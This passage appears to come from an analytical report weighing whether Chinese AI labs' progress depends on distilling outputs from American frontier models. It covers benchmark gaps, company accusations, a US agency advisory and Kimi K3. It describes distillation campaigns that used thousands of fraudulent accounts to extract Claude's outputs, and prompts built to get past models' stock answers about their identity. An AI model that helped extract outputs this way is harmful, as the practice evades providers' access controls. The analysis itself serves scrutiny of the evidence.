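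Epoch AI doubts that the compute saving reaches tenfold, which is roughly the gap between the leaders and labs such as MiniMax. A fourfold saving would be a large benefit, but a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be behind, as if it had two-fifths as much compute as the leader.

### Where copying falls short

Small models trained on R1's outputs lose much of its ability on hard problems. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME, the 7-billion one 55.5% and the 1.5-billion one 28.9%. Even the smallest scored 83.9% on the easier MATH-500, so a follower that looked only at that test would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability it had copied.

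Gains can also be narrow. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example solutions typically damaged a model's general abilities, while reinforcement learning directly from the base model did the least harm.

Qu cites research in which models that scored higher after fine-tuning sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. A lab that picks its traces to maximise accuracy right after fine-tuning may therefore choose the wrong starting point for reinforcement learning.

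The most capable teacher isn't always the best one. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, researchers gave three models the same 1.89 million questions and trained a student on each model's correct answers. The student trained on answers from AM-Thinking-v1, a 32-billion-parameter model, beat the students of DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on all four benchmarks, scoring 84.3% on the 2024 AIME. AM-Thinking-v1's traces varied more in length and were easier for a language model to predict, either of which may have helped. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models now make Claude and GPT unnecessary as teachers.

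Finally, a lab still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, following Lambert, says this is usually necessary for a model to reason well across many kinds of task. Experiments on smaller models support this. DeepSeek reported large further gains from applying reinforcement learning to R1's students, and *Magistral* describes "substantial boosts" from doing the same to a 24-billion-parameter student. The two labs' findings agree on this point, although the *Magistral* team presents its result as contradicting DeepSeek.

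A leader's traces therefore mainly shorten the first stage of a follower's work.

### Traces in place of experts

Traces also save a follower the cost of paying experts to write solutions. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (a different publication from Lambert's Interconnects), visited most of China's leading AI labs in 2026 and came to see distillation as a way to get data. He found no mature Chinese counterpart to the firms that sell expert-written solutions to American labs. One team told his group that it had tried local suppliers and found their work too poor and unreliable to use.

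In Xu's account, the shortage is much worse for some labs than for others. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no parent company to supply it, so they have more reason to take traces from American models. Anthropic's accusations named those three, which is consistent with his account. But Xu doesn't rule out that the larger companies distil too, and they may just have been better at avoiding detection.

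Xu's evidence is a series of conversations, and he gives no figures for how much data any lab lacks. But his explanation is plausible. He expects losing access to frontier outputs to be a temporary setback, because selling data has low barriers to entry and Chinese suppliers would appear if labs were willing to pay. The weaker results from human-written traces suggest that these suppliers might not directly replace a frontier model's reasoning. They could still provide new problems, answers and ways of checking them, which reinforcement learning needs anyway.

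### Can a student pass its teacher?

Xu says a student model "can never be more capable than the teacher", although he thinks its developers can find other ways to get ahead. This is roughly true of fine-tuning alone. R1's student models scored below R1 on every test that DeepSeek reported for them.

Even fine-tuning can make a student more reliable than its teacher on problems with known answers. If the teacher solves a problem on 30% of tries, the follower can discard the other 70% and train the student only on the correct traces. This can't help with problems the teacher never solves, because there are no correct traces to keep.

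Reinforcement learning removes that limit because it checks the student's answers against the correct ones, not the teacher's. DeepSeek's R1, for example, started from traces that came mostly from R1-Zero, and at that stage it was well behind R1-Zero in mathematics. By the end of its training it was slightly ahead on the AIME and far ahead in programming contests, though it never caught up on the Chinese olympiad. Both models had the same base and the same owner, so this was an easier case than a follower overtaking a leader, but it shows that a student's starting traces don't determine its final level.

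A model's outputs may stop helping a follower once it reaches about that model's level, but the follower's training doesn't have to stop there. DeepSeek thought that going beyond the frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, neither of which a follower can get from a leader's API.

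## How good is the evidence that followers trained on frontier outputs?

A frontier model's traces would save a follower compute and expert labour, so followers have a good reason to use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and several US government agencies say that Chinese followers have done so on a large scale. To support this, they need to show that a lab's staff collected frontier outputs (access) and that the lab trained a particular model on them (training use). If they claim that followers depend on leaders, they also need to show that the outputs made the model better or let the lab finish it sooner (benefit).

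A company that sells a frontier model can see what customers ask and what the model returns, but not what customers do with the text. It can therefore prove that a follower had access to the model much more easily than it can prove that the follower trained on the outputs, and it can hardly prove that the training helped.

### Papers that describe the practice

The best evidence that a developer trained on frontier outputs is its own description of doing so. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.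 They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Alibaba researchers described something similar in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write examples in foreign languages, improved and graded the results, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. This amounts to one of the accused followers admitting that it trained on frontier outputs, though the admission concerns languages and small models, not the reasoning of Alibaba's best model.

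In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Most examples come from universities and military institutes. Researchers at Xidian University had an early OpenAI model write eight responses to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. Members of a Chinese army unit distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code. Cheung points out that Chinese journals publish such work a year or two after it is done, so these papers show only the minimum of what Chinese researchers can do now.

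Cheung's study has some problems. It cites a paper on "backdoor attacks in federated learning" as an attempt to hide distillation, but the paper seems to be about secretly tampering with a model that many participants train together. Several footnotes seem to belong to other claims, which makes the study hard to check. Cheung also calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese AI in the summary but "not decisive" in the conclusion.

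Chinese researchers almost certainly train models on the outputs of American models, because they report doing so in their papers and had no reason to invent it. But the papers don't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot did the same for the models that compete with Claude and GPT.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic recorded

OpenAI was the first to accuse DeepSeek. Lambert recounts in Interconnects that OpenAI alleged, around the time of R1's release, that DeepSeek had taken o1's hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek later told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

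In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) says OpenAI warned that DeepSeek was collecting outputs to train R1's successor. Reuters' account, in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, quotes OpenAI as saying it knew DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. This charge is more serious than a suspicion because it links the activity to particular people and a purpose. But evidence about R1's successor can't show what DeepSeek used to train R1.

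Some people have since treated the accusation about R1 as settled. In testimony to the same committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and added that DeepSeek's paper describes using external data to improve the model. DeepSeek's papers do leave some of R1's sources unidentified, but that omission is not an admission of a distillation attack.

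The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

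Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 2026 letter to two US senators, attributing another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

No outsider has audited these figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by SCSP, an American think tank that wants the United States to protect its lead, calls them allegations by the provider, "not independently verified counts". The claims of access are still credible because they are specific, OpenAI reports similar activity, and the Chinese government has disputed them only in general terms.

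The evidence that a follower trained on frontier outputs is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Engineers using Claude to write software might also switch quickly, but ordinary customers rarely send variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, as Anthropic says distillation campaigns do. MiniMax probably trained on Claude's outputs, but this evidence doesn't prove it, because a lab comparing Claude with its own model on benchmarks might produce a similar pattern.

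Anthropic has several interests in the matter. Its terms restrict customers from using Claude to train competing models, and it has long supported US export controls on chips. It argues that fast Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people are wrong to see this progress as a sign that the controls have failed. Anthropic also accused Alibaba while preparing to sell shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well such a company can defend its lead against China. The accusation could also hurt the share sale, because investors who believe it may conclude that Anthropic's product is easy to copy. These interests give Anthropic a stronger motive to exaggerate how much distillation matters than to invent the exchanges.

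### What the volume can show

Anthropic counted exchanges, but the amount of training data depends on how much text each one contained. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies his assumption to each company, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused after he made his estimate.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption | Main targets |
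|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Agentic tasks, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

(In agentic tasks, a model operates software over many steps.)

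Lambert calls the total for Moonshot and MiniMax substantial. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to about 20 billion tokens, and he says ten times as much would be reasonable. Outputs on this scale could therefore supply the whole fine-tuning stage of a large model. They would still be only about 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3-Base.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. In agentic work, each new request usually repeats much of the conversation so far, so a total that includes prompts can count the same text many times. If an average exchange produced only 1,000 tokens of new text, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens between them.

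The number of exchanges doesn't show intent either. Anthropic says Alibaba's operators used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer could easily use. The suspicious part is the evidence that one organisation controlled all of the accounts. Some of the activity may also have been ordinary work, since the US agencies that later investigated say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software.

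Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He calls 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantial experiment, and thinks the work probably came from a small team that much of the company didn't know about. Anthropic says some requests used Claude as a reward model, grading responses for reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts. Even if each of DeepSeek's exchanges had graded one attempt, they would have covered less than 3% of a run that size.

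The case is less clear for reasoning traces, because a small number can make a big difference. At the top of Lambert's range, DeepSeek's exchanges contained nearly as much text as the 800,000 samples it used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, and other researchers turned a base model into a reasoning model with 20 traces. DeepSeek probably already had R1, which is a better reason to expect a small effect. Lambert assumes the Claude data was for a later model, such as V4, and a lab that can generate its own traces has less to gain from someone else's.

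A large volume of outputs also doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Lambert says researchers have seen many cases where training on a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. A lab might therefore collect billions of tokens and discard most of them.

The skills that followers targeted are more informative than the totals. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba mostly targeted coding and agentic work, not mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone had improved R1-Zero's software engineering only a little, so this pattern is consistent with followers being able to teach their models mathematical reasoning themselves but wanting a shortcut for skills that were harder to train.

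### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the companies' accusations and went further. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI). The agencies say that these six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

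They also say that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. This doesn't follow, because a lab can put a lot of effort into collecting data for one stage of training and still depend just as much on its base model and its own reinforcement learning.

A company can rely on frontier outputs for some skills and do without them for others. According to the agencies, StepFun used Claude and GPT outputs to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. But StepFun was also behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, the open project that matched DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results without example traces.

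The agencies may have better evidence than they can publish, including records from several providers. For DeepSeek, they list only models and skills, with no sample text or logs that an outsider could check. The US government also has an interest in the outcome. It restricts chip sales to China and announced further restrictions the day before Reuters' investigation appeared. If Chinese labs are catching up by copying, their progress is weaker evidence that those restrictions don't work.

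### The advisory's dates

The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out after that, so those eight can't have contributed to the original version of either model.

DeepSeek later released several updates, and some of those could fit. The table allows at least four weeks for DeepSeek to collect a model's outputs and train on them.

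| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Earliest version of V3 or R1 that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
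| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI has not used. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

V3.2 is the earliest DeepSeek model that could have used everything on the list. The last version of R1 came out in May 2025, too early to have used all of the listed models, and DeepSeek then combined its reasoning and chat models in V3.1. Four of the listed models came out after June 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, which doesn't fit a mid-2025 date well.

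The agencies most likely used "R1 and V3" loosely for all of DeepSeek's models from that period and got the end date wrong. If so, the list could still be accurate about which models DeepSeek's staff used. But it is poor evidence about the original R1, the model that started the argument.

The listed models that existed before R1 are also weak evidence that it learned to reason from frontier outputs, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were poor sources of long reasoning to train on. OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning DeepSeek supposedly copied, isn't on the list. The agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the nine skills they list include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, and leave out mathematics and competitive programming.

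The dates also weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, so it could not have included the cost of data from models that didn't exist yet.

The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2. A December update to M2 would fit the timeline. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and reuse, so using it wouldn't require unauthorised access. These mistakes don't undermine the claim that the labs had access, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which outputs went into which model.

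### Models that give another company's name

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as products of American companies. Cheung describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who used special prompts to get past the models' usual answers about their identity. Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered that it was Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. Both models, along with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, ranked at or near the top of the researchers' scale of suspected distillation.

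These answers are weak evidence that the labs deliberately trained on other models' outputs. The web is full of text in which ChatGPT names OpenAI as its maker. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model's training data included answers from OpenAI's models. Qwen-Max's answer is somewhat harder to explain with web text, because Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT and probably left less text online. But prompts designed to confuse a model about its identity may just lead it to produce a familiar name.

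A model that identifies itself correctly isn't necessarily independent, either, because a lab can remove or replace names in its training data. The agencies say that MiniMax tried to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product.

Writing style is harder to clean up. In mid-2025 Sam Paech, a developer who runs language-model benchmarks, noticed that R1-0528 favoured words typical of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the original R1 had sounded more like OpenAI's models. He suspected that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. The timing fits, since R1-0528 was the first DeepSeek version that could have used Gemini 2.5. But models can pick up similar habits from the same web pages, or from a third model that both labs used, so a similar style can suggest, but not prove, that one model was trained on another's outputs.

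Watermarks could provide better evidence. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text, and Cheung cites research showing that it can carry over into a model trained on that text. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July 2026 that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. If the government published the test, outsiders could repeat it on Chinese open-weight models. They would still have to rule out the possibility that the labs had collected watermarked text from the web by accident.

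### What China and the companies say

The Chinese government denies that its companies depend on distillation and defends the practice. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model for its new model, Kimi K3. A spokesperson replied in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that such accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

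The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument assumes that collecting data takes a long time, but Anthropic says MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new model within a day, and Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges supposedly took just over six weeks.

After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li, writing in the state-run Global Times, say the advisory provided no evidence. That is a fair complaint about what the agencies published on DeepSeek, but it doesn't address the account data that Anthropic says it has. China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to "high-level technological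 self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

Chinese officials were less absolute in private. AsiaOne reports that American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting if it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments.

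China has its own reasons to play down distillation. An admission would undercut its claims of self-reliance and make sanctions easier to justify. Its AI companies risk losing access to American models and customers. DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees covers R1 but not its later models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory. That tells us little, because companies often don't answer reporters the same day.

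### Evidence of benefit

The agencies say distillation gives Chinese companies much shorter development times and lower costs, but offer no comparison to support this. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

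Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign copies don't reproduce the full abilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted such models' abilities would hold up over time.

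Lambert thinks distillation can produce big gains for a lab that has no training pipeline of its own, but he doesn't consider it crucial to what Chinese labs can do after pre-training. He has an interest in keeping the practice acceptable, because he helped build Olmo 3, which was trained partly on OpenAI's outputs.

Anthropic and OpenAI can't measure from their own logs how much training on their outputs helped the accused labs' models. The accused labs could measure this by training one version of a model with the frontier outputs and another without them, but none of the six is known to have published such a test for a leading model.

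## How much of the followers' progress came from frontier outputs?

There is no direct test of how much frontier outputs helped, so the next best evidence is historical. Leading labs have restricted access to their models several times since 2024. If frontier outputs drove most of the followers' progress, followers should have fallen further behind after each restriction.

### What happened when leaders restricted access

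| Restriction | What it cut off | What followers could still use | Next strong release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, September 2024 | o1's reasoning traces | o1's answers and summaries; older models | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 |
| Google hides Gemini's reasoning, spring 2025 | Gemini's reasoning traces | Gemini's answers; R1's traces | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 |
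| Anthropic bars companies mostly owned by Chinese firms, September 2025 | Authorised access through foreign subsidiaries | Claude through fraudulent accounts; other companies' models | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 |
| Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from the public, 2026 | Everything Mythos writes | Claude Opus, Claude Fable and GPT models | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| American labs strengthen their defences against distillation, second half of 2026 | Some bulk collection | Data already collected; whatever got past the defences | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 |

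OpenAI's decision to hide o1's traces is the most informative, because no other company had a comparable model to copy when o1 came out. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, finds that open-weight models were closest to the closed frontier at about that time. So followers came closest when the outputs they were thought to need most were hidden. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had obtained o1's traces anyway, but R1-Zero reached a similar level in mathematics without any.

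When Google hid Gemini's reasoning traces, followers lost less, because anyone could already generate traces with R1. The change also came too late to affect DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, which sounded like Gemini. Two months later, Alibaba had a stronger reasoning model than that update, but Alibaba could have collected Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

Anthropic's ownership rule can't show how Chinese labs would have done without Claude. The company already refused to sell Claude in China, and the rule extended this to Chinese-owned businesses elsewhere. But Anthropic says Chinese labs held millions of exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

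Withholding Mythos cut off access more completely, but only to one model. Followers could still use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, notes that Mythos was left out of the rankings that placed Kimi K3 close to the frontier. Followers can therefore get closer to the best public model while falling further behind the best model overall.

### The gap on one scale

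The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can be used to compare models released years apart. The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The last column shows the days since a leader first released a model that scored at least as high as the follower's.

| Follower's model | Released | Score | Best public model that day | Gap | Days behind |
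|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o3, 147.1 | 5.1 | 162 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | 4.2 | 204 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 6.9 | 173 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 7.6 | 153 |
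| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 8.2 | 159 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 | 133 |

In the 18 months between R1 and K3, the best Chinese score rose by 17.6 points, or about 12 points a year. The best public score rose by 19.8 points, or about 13 a year, so the followers kept improving but fell slightly further behind.

The followers also sped up after Anthropic's ownership rule. The best Chinese score rose by about 8 points a year between R1's release and September 2025, and by about 12 a year from then until Qwen3.7-Max. Including K3 would make the second figure higher. This seems to count against the idea that followers depend on access, but they could also have sped up because they were collecting more frontier outputs. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges in April, May and early June 2026 to Alibaba's operators.

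The gap between a follower's model and the frontier can change within days as new models are released. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, it was 4 points behind the best public model. Google released Gemini 3 Pro 12 days later, and the gap grew to 7 points.

The 7-point gap isn't fixed, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds results. The same two models were 9 points apart in an earlier version of its data and 8 apart in an intermediate one. The models hadn't changed, so a shift of a point or two after some restriction means very little.

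### Turning points into months

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, R1's 3-point gap equals about two and a half months of frontier progress, K3's 5-point gap equals a little over four months, and the gap of 7 to 9 points in November 2025 equals six to eight months.

This conversion is rough because the frontier rises in jumps. On Epoch AI's scores, o1 was the first model to score higher than R1, and OpenAI released the full version of o1 34 days before R1 came out. The conversion gives a lag more than twice as long. For K3, the two methods happen to agree.

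Epoch AI's own averages don't fit the 14-point rate either. It reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would mean a lag of nearly seven months. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

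The rate may also have changed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's trend line predicted 168 for that week. Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, so the best public score rose by more than 11 points in five months, about twice the usual rate.

Epoch AI's September data doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares it with closed models on a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first closed model that had matched its score.

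| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

R1 is 130 days behind on this index but only 34 days behind on Epoch AI's. The indexes combine different tests, so R1 can beat OpenAI's early preview of o1 on one and only match it on the other.

Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight model. K3.1 Pro scored 337, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.2 scored 368. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5.1 on the ECI, it would be about 8 points behind Fable 5.2, which is the average gap for 2026.

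Amazon's Ergo was still almost six months behind, even though Amazon is an American company with far more money than Moonshot. Favorable access rules therefore aren't enough to keep a lab close to the frontier.

### Tests that labs can't prepare for

Followers may look closer than they are, because labs can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and distillation can make this worse.

*How far behind are open models?* checks for tuning to public benchmarks by separating them from private ones, whose questions nobody can download. It puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If the private tests are the better guide, the public ones understate the gap by about half. But the two sets of tests may also measure different skills, so tuning may not explain all of the difference.

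In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, lagged most in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. But V3.1 wasn't the strongest Chinese model at the time. It was almost 7 points below Qwen3-235B-Thinking in Epoch AI's data from that period, so CAISI's result is better evidence about DeepSeek than about followers in general.

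Kimi K3's results are uneven too. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that people who compared web pages built by different models rated K3 at 1,679 and Fable 5 at 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, they would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. But The Decoder says K3 lags far behind on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, where it solved only about 39% of the problems.

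Moonshot's choice of tests was more favorable to K3. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with K3, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), but Epoch AI scores Sol almost 4 points higher.

Frontier models don't always do better on unpublished questions. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) gave several models ten hacking scenarios based on flaws that his team had found and never made public. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese lab Z.AI, did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Z.AI had allegedly distilled. Overall, though, Epoch AI scores GLM 5.1 about 4 points below Opus 4.6.

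Lebovic's test is small and covers one subject. Anthropic also trains Claude to be careful about hacking, which may have hurt Opus's performance. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a follower can only be a weaker copy of its teacher. Newer American models still beat GLM 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

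### Did Kimi K3 come from Fable 5?

The White House says Moonshot copied Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, 37 days later.

That is too short for Fable 5's outputs to have shaped K3's base model. K3.1 Pro, which has the same base, uses about 104 billion parameters per token, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 uses a third as many parameters per token and took about three weeks to pre-train. With the same number of tokens and the same chips, K3 would have needed about nine weeks, followed by reinforcement learning.

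It is long enough for fine-tuning, however. Moonshot could have collected Fable 5's answers in June and used them in the last few weeks of training. It could also have used answers from older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had already been collecting.

K3 scored 6.3 points higher than K2.6, which Moonshot had released 87 days earlier. The frontier usually takes more than five months to gain that much. But K3 was a new and much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters compared with about one trillion for the K2 series, so a big improvement was likely with or without Fable 5.

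Moonshot denies that K3's improvement came from distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese technology columnist 佘 (2026) reports that the company credits changes to the model's design, including a new optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a form of attention that needs less compute, and a new way of using only part of the network for each token.

The columnist is right that a lab can't get such design changes by distillation, but K3 could have benefited from both. A better design makes pre-training more efficient, while a leader's outputs mostly help afterwards. So Fable 5's outputs may have improved K3 after pre-training, especially in coding, but they are unlikely to be the main source of its abilities.

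### What K3.1 added

K3.1 Pro is more informative, because Moonshot didn't train a new base model for it. Moonshot AI's *K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", meaning more training after the base model was finished. Moonshot says it rebuilt much of its software so that it could efficiently run reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once.

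The gains were large in some areas and smaller in others. 凤凰网 reports that K3.1 Pro scored 1,846 on a test of real office work, 312 points above K3. On the usual scale, judges would prefer its work to K3's about 86% of the time. Moonshot also gave both models questions designed to provoke false statements, and the share of false claims fell from 23.4% with K3 to 8.3% with K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's private test of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2%.

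Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its launch. It was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and behind Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. If Moonshot did learn from Fable, K3.1 Pro had by this measure passed one of the models Moonshot was learning from.

The lead over Fable didn't last. The columnist says K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on this index from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind again by early December. Whether followers seemed to be catching up could therefore have depended on whether someone measured in September, late October or December.

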